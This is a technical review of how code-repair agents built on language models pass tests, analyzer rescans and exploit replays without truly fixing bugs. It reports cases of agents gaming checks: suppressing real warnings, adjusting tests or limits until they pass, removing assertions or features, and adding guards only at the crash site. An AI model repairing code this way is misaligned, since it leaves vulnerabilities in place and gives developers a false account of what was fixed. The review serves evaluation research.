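One of the failures shows how a patch can fix only one code path. In the web framework Django, the administration page displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes instead of double. The generated test checked only the example in the issue, `{"foo": "bar"}`. The refined patch converted the value to JSON and, if the conversion failed, returned the placeholder used for empty values. It passed the generated test, but the developers' tests include a value that can't be converted and require the page to show it in Python's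 notation. The patched code would therefore hide data that the page should display.

Refinement with Claude produced 22 new passes but a net gain of only five correctly fixed issues. Eight of the 22 patches were correct, but one of those had already been correct before refinement, and refinement broke two other correct patches. The model changed only the code in 18 of the 22 cases, only the test in three, and both in one. The experiment allowed edits to the test, so these edits aren't the deliberate tampering covered in a later section.

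Hiding the generated test didn't help GPT-4o any more than it had helped Claude. When GPT-4o learned only whether the test had passed, 11 of 16 newly passing patches were wrong. When Claude no longer saw the test but still received the other diagnostic information, 13 of 18 were wrong.

Patches that failed the benchmark's tests also tended to have more changed lines that the generated test never ran. With Claude, the test ran every changed line in the median correct patch, but less than 80% of them in the median overfitting patch. Ahmed and colleagues suggest treating low coverage as a warning, since measuring it doesn't require the hidden tests. A changed line can still be wrong even if a test runs it, as in GenProg's median function.

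In another experiment, the researchers gave the models the developers' tests, as if the developers had written them before the repair. Among the patches that then passed these tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed the regression tests. Claude resolved 14 more issues than before. These low failure rates aren't comparable with the 22% and 33% in the table, because the developers' tests now guided the repair and only the regression tests were left to judge it. Regression tests can catch a patch that breaks something else, but not one that handles only the examples in the developers' tests.

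Feedback from visible tests worked much better in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026). Models wrote Python programs for 31 security-sensitive tasks and could revise each program up to twice if it failed a visible test. The hidden tests covered different behavior, such as another form of the same attack. Showing the model up to two selected failures at a time made 80 unsuccessful programs pass all the hidden tests and didn't break any that already passed. Showing it all the failure logs fixed 83 programs but broke 3.

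The quality of the tests may explain part of the difference from Ahmed and colleagues' results. For 22 of the 31 tasks, the researchers had confirmed that a secure program passed the tests and a deliberately vulnerable one failed, and three doctoral students had reviewed the material. The tasks were also smaller than repairs to a large codebase. But feedback stops once a program passes every visible test, and between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that reached that point, depending on the setup, failed a hidden test.

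### Whether stronger models overfit less

Models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o may produce fewer wrong patches that pass the tests. Claude's rate was lower than GPT-4o's in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, which is consistent with this, but two models are too few to show a trend.

*SWE-Gate* (2026) uses one set of tests for the reported issue and another for additional constraints, which the agents in this comparison had received. GPT-5.5, a newer model, produced 227 patches that passed the issue tests, but 67 of them (30%) failed the constraint tests. For the other three models combined, 154 of 417 such patches (37%) failed. These results are evidence that the issue tests were incomplete, but they don't show how much of the gap between issue-test and constraint-test results came from using tests to guide the repair.

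Xu and Wu examined the tests that a later model, gpt-5.6-sol, chose to run while repairing 110 tasks. They reran each check on the original code, the agent's patch at that moment, and the developers' fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare this way, 46% gave no useful evidence that the patch had fixed the bug, usually because they also passed on the original code. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted a patch supported only by such checks.

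When the system told the agent that a passing test had also passed on the original code, the share of these poorly supported submissions fell by 7.8 percentage points compared with a generic reminder to consider the evidence. The share of successful repairs did not detectably change. The 23.8% figure shows that a strong model can finish a repair without running a test capable of detecting the bug. It is not an error rate, because a poorly supported patch may still be correct.

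These results suggest that stronger models reduce the problem but don't remove it. None of them comes from repeating Ahmed and colleagues' experiment with a newer model, so they don't update the 22% figure.

### Reused tests and weak hidden tests

Repairs can look better than they are for two separate reasons. The tests that guided a repair may also judge it, which is called oracle reuse, or the judging tests may check too little, even if the repair system never saw them. The date-formatter test from the first section checks only that the output is a string, so it would accept almost any patch even when hidden from the repair system.

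Test reuse and weak hidden tests also need different remedies. To prevent reuse, evaluators need to withhold both the tests and their results until the system has chosen its final patch. Wu and colleagues point out that even repeated pass-or-fail messages influence which patch the system selects. A test used during repair can stay in the project's test suite, but passing it no longer counts as a held-out check. Weak hidden tests need better inputs and more thorough output checks, and more secrecy won't help.

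Hidden tests can also be too strict. Suppose 100 patches pass the visible tests and 30 of them are wrong. If the hidden tests catch 20 of those 30, the measured overfitting rate will be 20%. If they also reject 7 correct patches, perhaps because the tests expect a particular error message, the measured rate will be 27%. This is closer to the true 30% only because the two errors partly cancel out.

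Ahmed and colleagues' 22% could therefore be too low or too high, and they note that they did not separate faulty patches from faulty tests. Audits of SWE-bench's hidden tests, covered in a later section, have found errors in both directions. Wu and colleagues cite an early inspection which found that 10% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite lacked information needed to solve them, including names or exact strings missing from the issue.

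When Smith and colleagues swapped the two suites, patches built with the KLEE tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the KLEE tests. They concluded that the KLEE tests were a poorer guide for repair. But the swap also changed which tests judged the patches, so part of the difference may be only because the instructor's tests were harder to pass.

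*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, uses a fixed reference to separate overfitting from the effect of a harder hidden set. In a task about designing concrete buildings, six models scored better on the cases they could practice on than on the hidden ones. Their scores dropped by 0.107 more than those of the reference, the best-known designs (95% confidence interval 0.019 to 0.187). About half of that excess was related to building size, which carried more weight in the hidden set, so not all of the excess was overfitting.

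In program repair, the developers' fix can serve as a more limited control for the tests. If the fix fails a generated test, that test may be wrong or too specific. But benchmark builders choose hidden tests that the developers' fix passes, so running the fix on them can't show whether they would reject other correct patches.

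## Static analyzers that confirm their own alerts

A static analyzer reads code instead of running it, so one rule can cover inputs that nobody thought to test. But it reports only the kinds of defect its rules describe.

Many security rules follow data through a program. The analyzer marks the places where untrusted data enters, called sources, and the operations where such data can do harm, called sinks. Data from a source is tainted, and it stays tainted when the program copies it or builds it into something else. If tainted data can reach a sink without a step that makes it safe, the analyzer raises an alert. This function would trigger one:

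```python
def find_user(request, db):
    name = request.args["name"]
    query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
    return db.execute(query)
```

The source is the name in the web request, and the sink is the call that runs the database query. Someone who enters a quotation mark followed by database commands can make the database run those commands. According to GitHub's *Fixing security vulnerabilities with AI*, an alert for this kind of flaw points to where the program builds the query from tainted data and lists one or more paths the data could take to get there. The usual repair sends the name to the database separately from the query, so the database never treats it as a command.

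### Why an alert disappears

That repair clears the alert, but so do several other changes.

| Change to `find_user` | Alert on the next scan | Vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Send the name separately from the query | Gone | Gone |
| Delete the function | Gone | Gone, along with the search feature |
| Add a comment telling the analyzer to ignore the line | Gone | Still there |
| Insert a blank line above the query | Reported one line lower | Still there |
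| Pass the name through a library call the analyzer has no model of | Gone | Still there |

A tool that matches alerts by line number will count the old alert as fixed when the line moves. The last row arises because analyzers usually don't read library code. They rely on hand-written models of what each library call does with its data, and they lose track of the data at any call that has no model. Cao, Ding and Xu (2026), in *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, silenced the analyzer CodeQL on 26.2% of 172 vulnerable flows with edits that deliberately kept the vulnerability, and concluded that a cleared alert is weak evidence of a fix.

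An alert can also vanish because the scan changed. Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, ran seven configurations of three analyzers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects, half from before a security fix and half from after. Every run of one analyzer, Semgrep, reported success, but in 79% of cases the logs contained parsing errors or timeouts. Tang and colleagues also cite a study of 114 CodeQL versions in which CodeQL stopped detecting 21 known vulnerabilities after a version change. A rescan is therefore informative only if it uses the same version and rules as the first scan and finishes analyzing the patched files.

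A warning can also remain after a vulnerability is fixed. In HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic, an overflow-style warning appeared both before and after the developers fixed a vulnerability, moving only from line 57 to line 64. The warning was unrelated to the vulnerability. The fix rejected an empty header and didn't change the line in the warning.

Across all the snapshots, the number of alerts in the changed files hardly distinguished vulnerable code from fixed code. In a random pair of one vulnerable and one fixed snapshot, the vulnerable one would have more alerts between 49.5% and 52.6% of the time, depending on the configuration and counting ties as half. This is a reason not to treat a clean scan as a sign that code is secure, but it isn't a false acceptance rate, because most of these vulnerabilities were not found through an alert.

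### CodeCureAgent's acceptance rule

Hu and colleagues reviewed 64 vulnerability repair tools and named seven that rescan the patched program. RLFixer, for example, reruns the resource-leak detector to confirm that the leaks it found are gone. SMARTSHIELD uses three analyzers, and ContractTinker uses the language model GPT-4 to check the patch. Hu and colleagues warn that static validation often misses vulnerabilities because its rules are limited.

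Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *CodeCureAgent*, built a repair agent for warnings from SonarQube, a widely used analyzer. One part of the agent decides whether a warning is real or a false alarm. A second part then fixes the code or, for a false alarm, suppresses the warning, usually with a comment on the line. The system accepts the change if it passes three checks:

1. The project builds.
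2. SonarQube no longer reports the target warning and reports no new ones.
3. The project's test suite passes.

If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again. The system handles moved lines by mapping each line of the old code to its place in the new code before comparing warnings. If an agent deletes a flagged line and reinserts it elsewhere, the system counts the warning there as new and rejects the patch.

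The agent may also edit a failing test if it decides that the test is wrong. In one case it replaced `\n` with the operating system's line ending. A test that simulated Windows then failed because it still split the output at `\n`, so the agent corrected the test. That edit was reasonable, but the third check isn't a fixed standard if the agent can change the tests.

On 1,000 warnings from 106 Java projects, the agent produced accepted patches for 96.8%. Joos and colleagues then inspected 291 of the warnings by hand, one for each SonarQube rule in the sample, and judged 86.3% of the results correct. The other 40 went wrong in different ways:

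| Outcome among the 291 inspected warnings | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct classification and correct patch | 251 |
| Real warning treated as a false alarm | 19 |
| False alarm treated as a real warning | 5 |
| Correct classification, but no patch passed the checks | 8 |
| Correct classification and a passing patch, but the patch was wrong | 8 |

The published figures imply a false discovery rate of 9% to 11%, or 26 to 32 wrong patches among roughly 280 accepted. Among correctly classified warnings, 259 patches passed and 8 of them were wrong. Only one suppression in the full set of 1,000 failed the checks, so at least 18 of the 19 mistaken suppressions passed, bringing the number of wrong patches to at least 26. It could be as high as 32, depending on how many of the other misclassified warnings ended in a passing patch. The gap between 96.8% and 86.3% does not measure this rate, because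 the two figures come from different sets of warnings and the second counts failures to produce a patch.

One author did the inspection alone, discussing only unclear cases with the others. Of the 1,000 warnings, 88% were "code smells", mostly problems of style and maintainability. The rate could be quite different for security alerts, which made up about 3% of the sample.

Most of the wrong patches that passed were suppressions, which a rescan can't catch. A suppression comment removes the warning without changing how the program runs, so the build and the tests pass too. Suppressions made up 303 of the 968 accepted patches. For these, the evidence that the agent had acted correctly was its own classification, which was right for 81 of the 100 suppressions inspected. Joos and colleagues point out that a mistaken suppression leaves a problem unrepaired but doesn't introduce a new one. However,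 it hides the problem from the next developer, and SonarQube's suppression comment also silences every other warning on the same line.

Feedback from the checks can also shape parts of a fix that no check evaluates. One security warning concerned a program that unpacked archives without limiting their size, which left it open to a "zip bomb", a small file that expands to an enormous one. The agent added limits on the size and compression ratio. Two existing tests then failed because their archives exceeded the ratio limit, so the agent raised it until they passed. The paper presents this as a success, and it may well be one. But the acceptance rule doesn't include trying to unpack a malicious archive, so passing it doesn't show that the higher limit still stops a zip bomb.

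### How many bad patches a rescan rejects

Joos and colleagues also measured how many patches would have slipped through if the system had run fewer checks:

| Checks run | Accepted patches that the full rule would reject |
|---|---|
| None | 249 |
| Build only | 123 |
| Build and rescan | 9 |
| Build, rescan and tests | 0, by definition |

The rescan therefore rejected more than a hundred patches that compiled but left the warning in place or caused a new one, and the tests rejected only nine more. These numbers don't show how many of the remaining patches were correct. The tests may have rejected so few because few patches broke anything, or because few tests ran the changed code.

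Older tools also benefit from such screening. iSMELL asks a language model for a fix once and does not validate the answer. When Joos and colleagues ran iSMELL on the same warnings with the same model, it proposed a change for all 1,000 warnings, but only 628 of the changes passed the three checks.

This process takes little time or money. CodeCureAgent averaged 4.4 minutes and 2.9 cents of model use per warning, and building, testing and rescanning took about 40% of the time. A rescan can also run on every later version of the program, so it will catch the same pattern if someone reintroduces it. It needs no expected output or working exploit, so it is practical for alerts in code that has neither. These are good reasons to run the rescan on every patch and to reject any that fails to clear a genuine alert.

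### GitHub's autofix

GitHub's code scanning service finds vulnerabilities with CodeQL, and its autofix feature uses a language model to suggest repairs. To develop the first version, GitHub collected more than 1,400 JavaScript and TypeScript alerts from open-source projects and ran autofix on each of them. By the criteria it published in 2024, a suggestion succeeded only if it met four conditions:

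- It removed the CodeQL alert.
- It introduced no new CodeQL alerts.
- It produced no syntax errors.
- It didn't change the outcome of any of the project's tests.

The last condition differs slightly from CodeCureAgent's. It compares test results before and after the change, so it works even on a project where some tests already fail. GitHub also chose only alerts in code that the project's tests covered. A user's alert may be in code that no test runs, where unchanged test results provide no evidence about the fix.

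GitHub used these conditions to compare prompts and settings, and reports that its success rate tripled. This is a form of oracle reuse at the level of the product instead of the individual patch, because GitHub used the same conditions to guide the improvements and to measure them. GitHub also had people periodically review some results, partly to check the accuracy of the automated verdicts. It didn't publish how often the reviewers disagreed with those verdicts, so the reported increase doesn't show how many fixes were correct.

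The current version uses the rescan more directly. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview*, released in July 2026, an agent explores the codebase, writes a fix and reruns the original analysis. If the alert remains, the agent tries again. It then opens a draft pull request, a proposed change that a person reviews before merging. Fixes typically take two to four minutes. Rerunning CodeQL is the only validation step GitHub names.

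That step doesn't work for every alert. GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning* says that the agent reruns a standard set of CodeQL queries, so it can't confirm fixes for alerts from a customer's own queries or from the extended security set. If only a custom or extended query can raise an alert, the standard scan would have been clean even before the fix. Some tests in Xu and Wu's study had the same problem because they passed on both the original and the patched code. A simple safeguard is to scan the original program first with the same settings and confirm that the alert appears.

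### Repairing code that was never broken

Analyzers also raise alerts about correct code. In Amidst, one of the projects in the CodeCureAgent study, a function named `compareNewerIsGreater` takes two versions and passes them in reverse order to `compareNewerIsLower`. SonarQube warned that the arguments looked swapped. The swap was deliberate, since it reverses the comparison. Undoing the swap would clear the warning and compile, but the function would sort versions backwards. CodeCureAgent looked up where the program used both functions and suppressed the warning.

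Another SonarQube warning flagged a private field for deletion because it appeared unused, but code that the Lombok library generates for the class did use it. A later version of SonarQube no longer makes this mistake. Among the 62 warnings in the study that the older repair tool Sorald could handle, Joos and colleagues found six false alarms where following the rule would have broken the code.

Accepting a patch only if it removes the alert is a flawed rule because some alerts are false. A patch for a false alarm should leave the code's behavior unchanged, but it will then fail the rescan unless it suppresses the warning. If the rule forbids suppression, an agent can pass only by changing correct code. Allowing suppression means the agent can hide real defects, as CodeCureAgent did 19 times in the inspected sample. Deciding whether an alert is real therefore requires evidence other than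 the rescan.

Several recent studies show that language models sometimes damage correct code when they try to repair it, although none of these studies used alerts from a static analyzer. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) repeatedly asked two small models to find and fix bugs in 800 C++ programs from programming contests. The models didn't see test results or their own earlier edits. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made one small edit per round, it broke a correct program in 29.3% of rounds and repaired an incorrect one in only 2.3%. When it rewrote the whole file each time, the rates were 16.5% and 10.1%, and with more random sampling both fell below 2%. In some programs, the model kept adding and removing the same changes.

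In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), an agent is told that its correct work is faulty, which is closer to an analyzer's false alarm. The message pressures the agent but doesn't prescribe a fix, and the agent can't verify the claim from the files it has. According to Farrag's summary in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), agents damaged correct work in all six areas tested, including coding.

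Farrag's own experiment suggests that newer models do less harm. Six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewed short Python and Java programs and had to explain and fix any they rejected. With errors in the benchmark's labels corrected by Farrag, the models wrongly rejected 5.9% of the correct programs. Some of their fixes for those programs introduced failures, but a model could damage only the programs it had rejected. The programs were much smaller than the codebases that analyzers usually scan, and the models were not given an alert saying that something was wrong.

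### New security flaws that the first check missed

A patch can resolve the reported problem and create another that the original detector doesn't check for. The tests in SWE-bench, for example, weren't designed to find new vulnerabilities. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for such vulnerabilities with the static analyzers CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit.

The researchers scanned every changed file before and after each patch and kept only the new alerts. At least two of the three analyzers had to report a new problem in the same file. One researcher then inspected each candidate and discarded the false alarms.

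| Source of patches | Issues in the set | Candidates after the vote | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | about 21,000 | 185 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | about 21,000 | 17 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 195 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
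| Developers | 2,294 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

One of Llama's patches, for the quantum computing library Qiskit, ran user input as Python code, while the developers' version strictly filtered the input first. For an issue about strengthening password protection, Llama wrote a new scheme based on SHA-256 instead of upgrading the existing one. SHA-256 is fast to compute, which helps attackers guess passwords. The patch also checked passwords with MD5, an even weaker method. A test that logs in with the right password and then with a wrong one would pass in either case.

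Llama introduced about 11 times as many confirmed vulnerabilities as the developers did on the same issues, but in only 0.6% of those issues. The newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers two, a difference too small to be meaningful. OpenHands, a repair agent, had the highest count on the smaller set, but 35 of its 44 vulnerabilities came from three issues where it had rewritten large parts of the program. One of those patches was more than 500,000 lines long.

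The study included patches whether or not they resolved the issue, and OpenHands resolved only 29%, so the counts don't give the share of accepted patches that are insecure. The counts could be too low, because the vote discarded anything only one analyzer found, or too high, because the inspector assumed an attacker could control the input to any function in question.

A rescan with a single analyzer can miss vulnerabilities in a patch. CodeQL raised none of the 71 new alerts on GPT-5.4 nano's patches, so with the study's settings, a rule that allowed no new CodeQL alerts would have accepted all three confirmed vulnerabilities.

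However, an acceptance rule that rejected every patch with a new alert from any of the three tools would have blocked a great deal of ordinary work. The developers' own patches triggered more than 1,000 new alerts across the full set, and only 12 proved to be vulnerabilities after the vote and the inspection. Requiring two tools to agree removes most of that noise, but it also lets through any flaw that only one of them can detect.

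## Crashing inputs and exploits replayed after the patch

A crash is a real failure, whereas a static analyzer can raise an alert about correct code. PoC replay runs the crashing input again on the patched program, and the patch passes if the sanitizer no longer reports an error. For flaws that don't crash the program, such as database command injection, the PoC is usually a script that carries out an attack, and the patch passes if the attack no longer works.

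Some researchers promoted replay as a stricter alternative to ordinary tests. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *VulnRepairEval* that a program can pass its unit tests and still be open to attack. Their benchmark of 23 Python vulnerabilities counts a repair as successful only if the original exploit fails on the patched code. The best of 12 language models repaired five. The paper also lists incomplete fixes by human developers, including one in the PyYAML library that still let attackers run code.

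A working exploit proves that a program is vulnerable, but a patch can stop the exploit without properly fixing the vulnerability. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWE-bench* that a patch may block one form of an attack and leave others open, or disable the whole feature. Running the program's functional tests as well catches some patches that break a feature. In *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of 100 Python vulnerabilities, these tests rejected one in eight of the patches that had stopped the exploit.

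### Guards at the crash site

A sanitizer stops a program where an error does damage, which may be far from the code that caused the error. The quickest way to pass a replay is to add a bounds check, a check for a missing value, an early return or another guard there, which blocks the crash but leaves the cause in place.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language that compiles a program into bytecode and runs it on a virtual machine. When a call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler has to pack them into an array, which the virtual machine expects. In one kind of assignment, two extra values count toward the 15, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but one line used 14. With 13 arguments, the compiler left them unpacked, and the virtual machine treated an ordinary value as the address of an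 array and read memory it shouldn't have.

The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, where the crash occurred, that the value really was an array. The PoC stopped crashing, but two problems remained:

- Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way without the new check. A similar assignment to part of an array still reads the wrong memory.
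- If the first argument happens to be an array, the new check passes. The program then unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list and silently computes a wrong result.

The second problem is arguably worse than the original bug, because the program now gives a wrong answer without crashing.

A guard can also block too much. In a case from *ContraFix* (2026), a patch stopped an attack by requiring three header fields to appear on one line. The format allows headers to span several lines, so the patched program rejected valid input. No malicious input can expose this mistake, because the guard is supposed to reject malicious input.

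Agents sometimes guard the crash site even after working out the cause. Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, examined how OpenAI's coding agent Codex repaired libsndfile, an audio library. A malformed file could declare a block size that didn't fit the layout the decoder assumed, making the decoder write past the end of its buffer. Codex correctly reasoned that it should reject any file whose block size wasn't a suitable multiple. After reading more of the code, it dropped that check and put guards around the writes in the decoding loop instead.

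The crash report probably encourages this habit. It lists the functions that were running when the program failed, known as the crash stack, and agents tend to edit one of them. Shen and colleagues point out this pattern in SEC-bench, an existing benchmark of 300 C and C++ vulnerabilities, where 81% of the patches from Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a function on the crash stack.

That figure alone doesn't show a problem, because the stack is often the right place to look. Wang, Basque and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about 60% of fixes changed a function on it. The 92 SEC-bench tasks where the developers' fix was somewhere else are more telling. In 64% of those, the agent's patch still changed a function on the stack and passed the replay. Some of these patches may be correct, but the replay can't distinguish them from the guards.

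### A patch that rejects a valid call

*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a bug in PHP's `range()` function to show how a patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. The function returns the values between two endpoints, so given two letters, it counts through the alphabet. The endpoints can also be a number and a numeric string, as in `range(9.9, '0')`, which should count down from 9.9 in steps of one.

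The function checked whether both endpoints were strings by adding their internal type codes. A string has code 6, so the function took any total below 12 to mean that at least one endpoint was not a string. But a decimal number has code 5, which also makes 12 when added to code 7. For such a pair, PHP tried to read a number as a string and crashed.

The developers replaced the sum with a separate check of each endpoint, so a mixed pair now goes to the code that handles numbers. The generated patch did not change the faulty sum. Instead, it checks that both endpoints are strings just before the function reads them as text, and raises an error if either is not.

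The generated patch and the developers' patch both stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the developers added a test with their fix that calls `range(9.9, '0')` and requires the ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9. The generated patch fails that test with the error that the first argument must be a valid string. PHP's specification allows endpoints of different types, so the generated patch is wrong.

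As with patch A for the `mean` function in the first section, the crash report doesn't contain the right answer. Replaying `range(9.9, '0')` repeatedly would not reveal the error unless someone compared the output with the correct list.

### How often plausible patches fail the developers' tests

Developers often turn a PoC into a test of this kind by running it on the fixed program and recording the correct result. Yu and colleagues built PVBench, a benchmark of 209 vulnerabilities with such tests from 20 C and C++ projects. They ran three repair systems (PatchAgent, San2Patch and SWE-agent), each with GPT-4.1 and with Claude Sonnet 4, and made five attempts per vulnerability with each combination.

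The 6,270 attempts produced 2,952 patches that passed both the PoC and the project's existing tests. Of these, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the tests the developers wrote with their own fix. The rate ranged from 32% to 50% across the six combinations of system and model, so the result doesn't depend on one weak tool.

The failures were concentrated in certain vulnerabilities:

| Patches that passed the PoC and existing tests | Vulnerabilities |
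|---|---|
| There were none | 14 (7%) |
| All passed the developers' new tests | 65 (31%) |
| Some passed the new tests and some failed | 71 (34%) |
| All failed the new tests | 59 (28%) |

For the 59 vulnerabilities in the last row, up to 30 attempts by different systems and models produced only patches that failed the new tests. A system that kept trying until a patch passed the PoC and existing tests would have accepted a wrong one every time, and voting among the passing patches would not have helped. As with the students' missile programs, separate attempts can all fail because the problem itself is misleading.

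Yu and colleagues read the 1,250 failing patches and compared them with the developers' fixes. They judged that 680 changed the right place but broke the program's specification, as the `range()` patch did. Another 515 changed a different function from the one the developers fixed, which the researchers took as a sign that the system had missed the root cause. The remaining 55 failed because of poor coding practice, such as an overflow check that a C++ compiler may legally remove.

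One of the 515 comes from the standard Python interpreter. Classes in Python's syntax-tree module must have a list named `_fields`. A script could delete the list and then create an object, which crashed the interpreter. The generated patch made the general-purpose function where the crash occurred check for a missing value. The developers instead changed the code that creates the object, so it no longer treats the list as optional.

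The researchers also reviewed the 1,702 patches that had passed the developers' tests:

| Judgment of the reviewers | Patches |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the developers' fix | 1,266 (74.4%) |
| Correct, but less clear than the developers' fix | 208 (12.2%) |
| Correct, but less efficient | 56 (3.3%) |
| Avoids or disables a check without fixing the fault | 172 (10.1%) |

Patches in the last group, for example, removed a failing assertion or allocated far more memory than the program needed so that an out-of-range access would land somewhere harmless. Yu and colleagues consider these patches incorrect even though they pass every test. Adding them to the 1,250 brings the total to 1,422 wrong patches out of 2,952, or 48%.

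### Newer agents on harder crashes

The models in that experiment date from 2025, and stronger ones now pass PoC replay almost every time. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks. Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a set of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, to find out how many such passes were real repairs. They chose only vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the crash stack. Every agent received the sanitizer report, the PoC and a command for rerunning it, which made oracle reuse possible.

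A patch solves a task only if it passes two further kinds of check. The first uses other inputs that trigger the same flaw. The researchers found these inputs with fuzzers before the evaluation, and one of the two fuzzing methods found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability. The second covers ordinary behavior. The patched program must pass the project's unit tests, and on harmless inputs it must trigger no sanitizer errors and produce the same output as the program with a reference fix that the researchers had reviewed by hand.

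The table shows six of the 11 agents. Atlantis and RoboDuck are specialized repair systems that placed in the top three of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and OpenHands is an open-source framework for coding agents.

| Agent | Passed the original PoC | Passed all crashing inputs | Passed the behavior checks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
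| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |

Across all 11 agents, 83.1% of attempts passed the original PoC and 45.3% solved the task. Replaying only the original PoC therefore inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83. About 45% of the patches that stopped the reported crash failed the fuller validation. This false discovery rate was 39% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, or 81 of 207 patches.

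Replay was also a poor way to rank the agents. OpenHands scored much higher on replay with GPT-5 than with Gemini 3.5 Flash (96.2% against 77.9%), but it solved slightly fewer tasks with GPT-5.

These rates are close to PVBench's 42%, but the benchmarks count different patches. PVBench counted a patch as plausible only if it passed the existing tests as well as the PoC. PatchBench counts every patch that stopped the original crash, and its tasks are the ones where a guard at the crash site is least likely to be a real repair. Its rates are probably too high for a typical crash report. Still, they show that a strong agent can pass nearly every replay while roughly two in five of its passing patches are wrong.

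Incomplete guards were the most common failure, accounting for 41 of Codex's 81 wrong patches. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before the line where it overflowed, but other crashing inputs carried the same bad values into other arrays. Some agents removed the feature instead. Buttercup, another system from the DARPA competition, stopped an overflow in the network analysis library nDPI by deleting the entire block that extracts information about encrypted connections.

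Raising the budget limit from $5 to $25 per task increased the share of tasks that Codex solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%, with no gains beyond $15. This may be partly because an agent has no reason to keep looking once its patch passes the replay. Sixty-seven of the 213 tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

Shen and colleagues reviewed patches that had passed every check in the fuller validation and found that 7.1% of those from Codex and 6.8% of those from Atlantis left part of the root cause unfixed.

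### Fixes that agents may have memorized

Public benchmarks can also make agents look better than they are, because the vulnerabilities are often years old and a model may have seen the developers' fixes during training. An agent could then reproduce a fix from memory without diagnosing the bug.

Shen and colleagues looked for such patches on SEC-bench with a similarity score. The score compares the added and removed lines of two patches, ignoring comments and message wording, as well as the structure of the surrounding code. Three researchers labeled pairs of patches by hand to set the threshold for a close match. On a second set of 100 patches, the score produced no false matches.

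| Model and agent | Close matches, model given only the relevant code | Close matches, agent with the whole codebase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, with OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% |

On average, about 25% of the agents' patches closely matched the historical fix. In one of these, for the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same condition in the same place as the developers had, and little besides the error message was different.

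A patch can closely match the original without having been memorized, because many security fixes are a line or two long and two competent programmers may write the same bounds check. The agents' higher rate could also mean that access to the whole codebase helped them find the right repair. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra context helps a model recall the old patch, but they acknowledge that nobody outside the AI companies can check what was in the training data.

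PatchBench was meant to make memorized fixes less useful. The researchers moved each old vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops. Close matches fell to between 0% and 1.4%. This is consistent with memorization on SEC-bench, but PatchBench's tasks are also harder. About 40% of the patches there had a similarity score of zero, often because the agent had edited the wrong place, so we can't tell from the drop how much of the 25% came from memory.

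Memorization is a different problem from the guards, because a memorized patch can be correct, and a developer who needs that bug fixed has no reason to reject it. But memorized fixes make it harder to predict from a benchmark how the agent will do on a new vulnerability, where it has no fix to remember. In the earlier formula, a benchmark with memorized fixes overstates p, so the false discovery rate on new bugs will be higher than the benchmark suggests.

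A model that recalls a faulty historical fix can also reproduce its fault. While building PatchBench, Shen and colleagues found a supposed security fix in the graphics library Skia that only changed how the fuzzer's input was interpreted. The PoC no longer triggered the overflow, but the code still contained it. To guard against recall, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues plant new vulnerabilities in real projects and require their checks to reject the published fix for the old vulnerability.

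### What the revert check adds

A replay is also worthless if the run was invalid. Even when the patched program builds and runs, a server the PoC needs may have shut down, or the first run may have used up a file the second run required.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, address this with a revert check in BugStone-E2E, a system from IBM that finds and repairs vulnerabilities. It has three steps:

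1. Run the PoC on the original program, where it must work.
2. Apply the patch and run the PoC again, which must now fail.
3. Remove the patch and run the PoC once more, which must work again.

If the failure returns in the third step, the test setup still works, and the patch very likely stopped the failure. This check adds only one build and run to a replay that begins with the original program.

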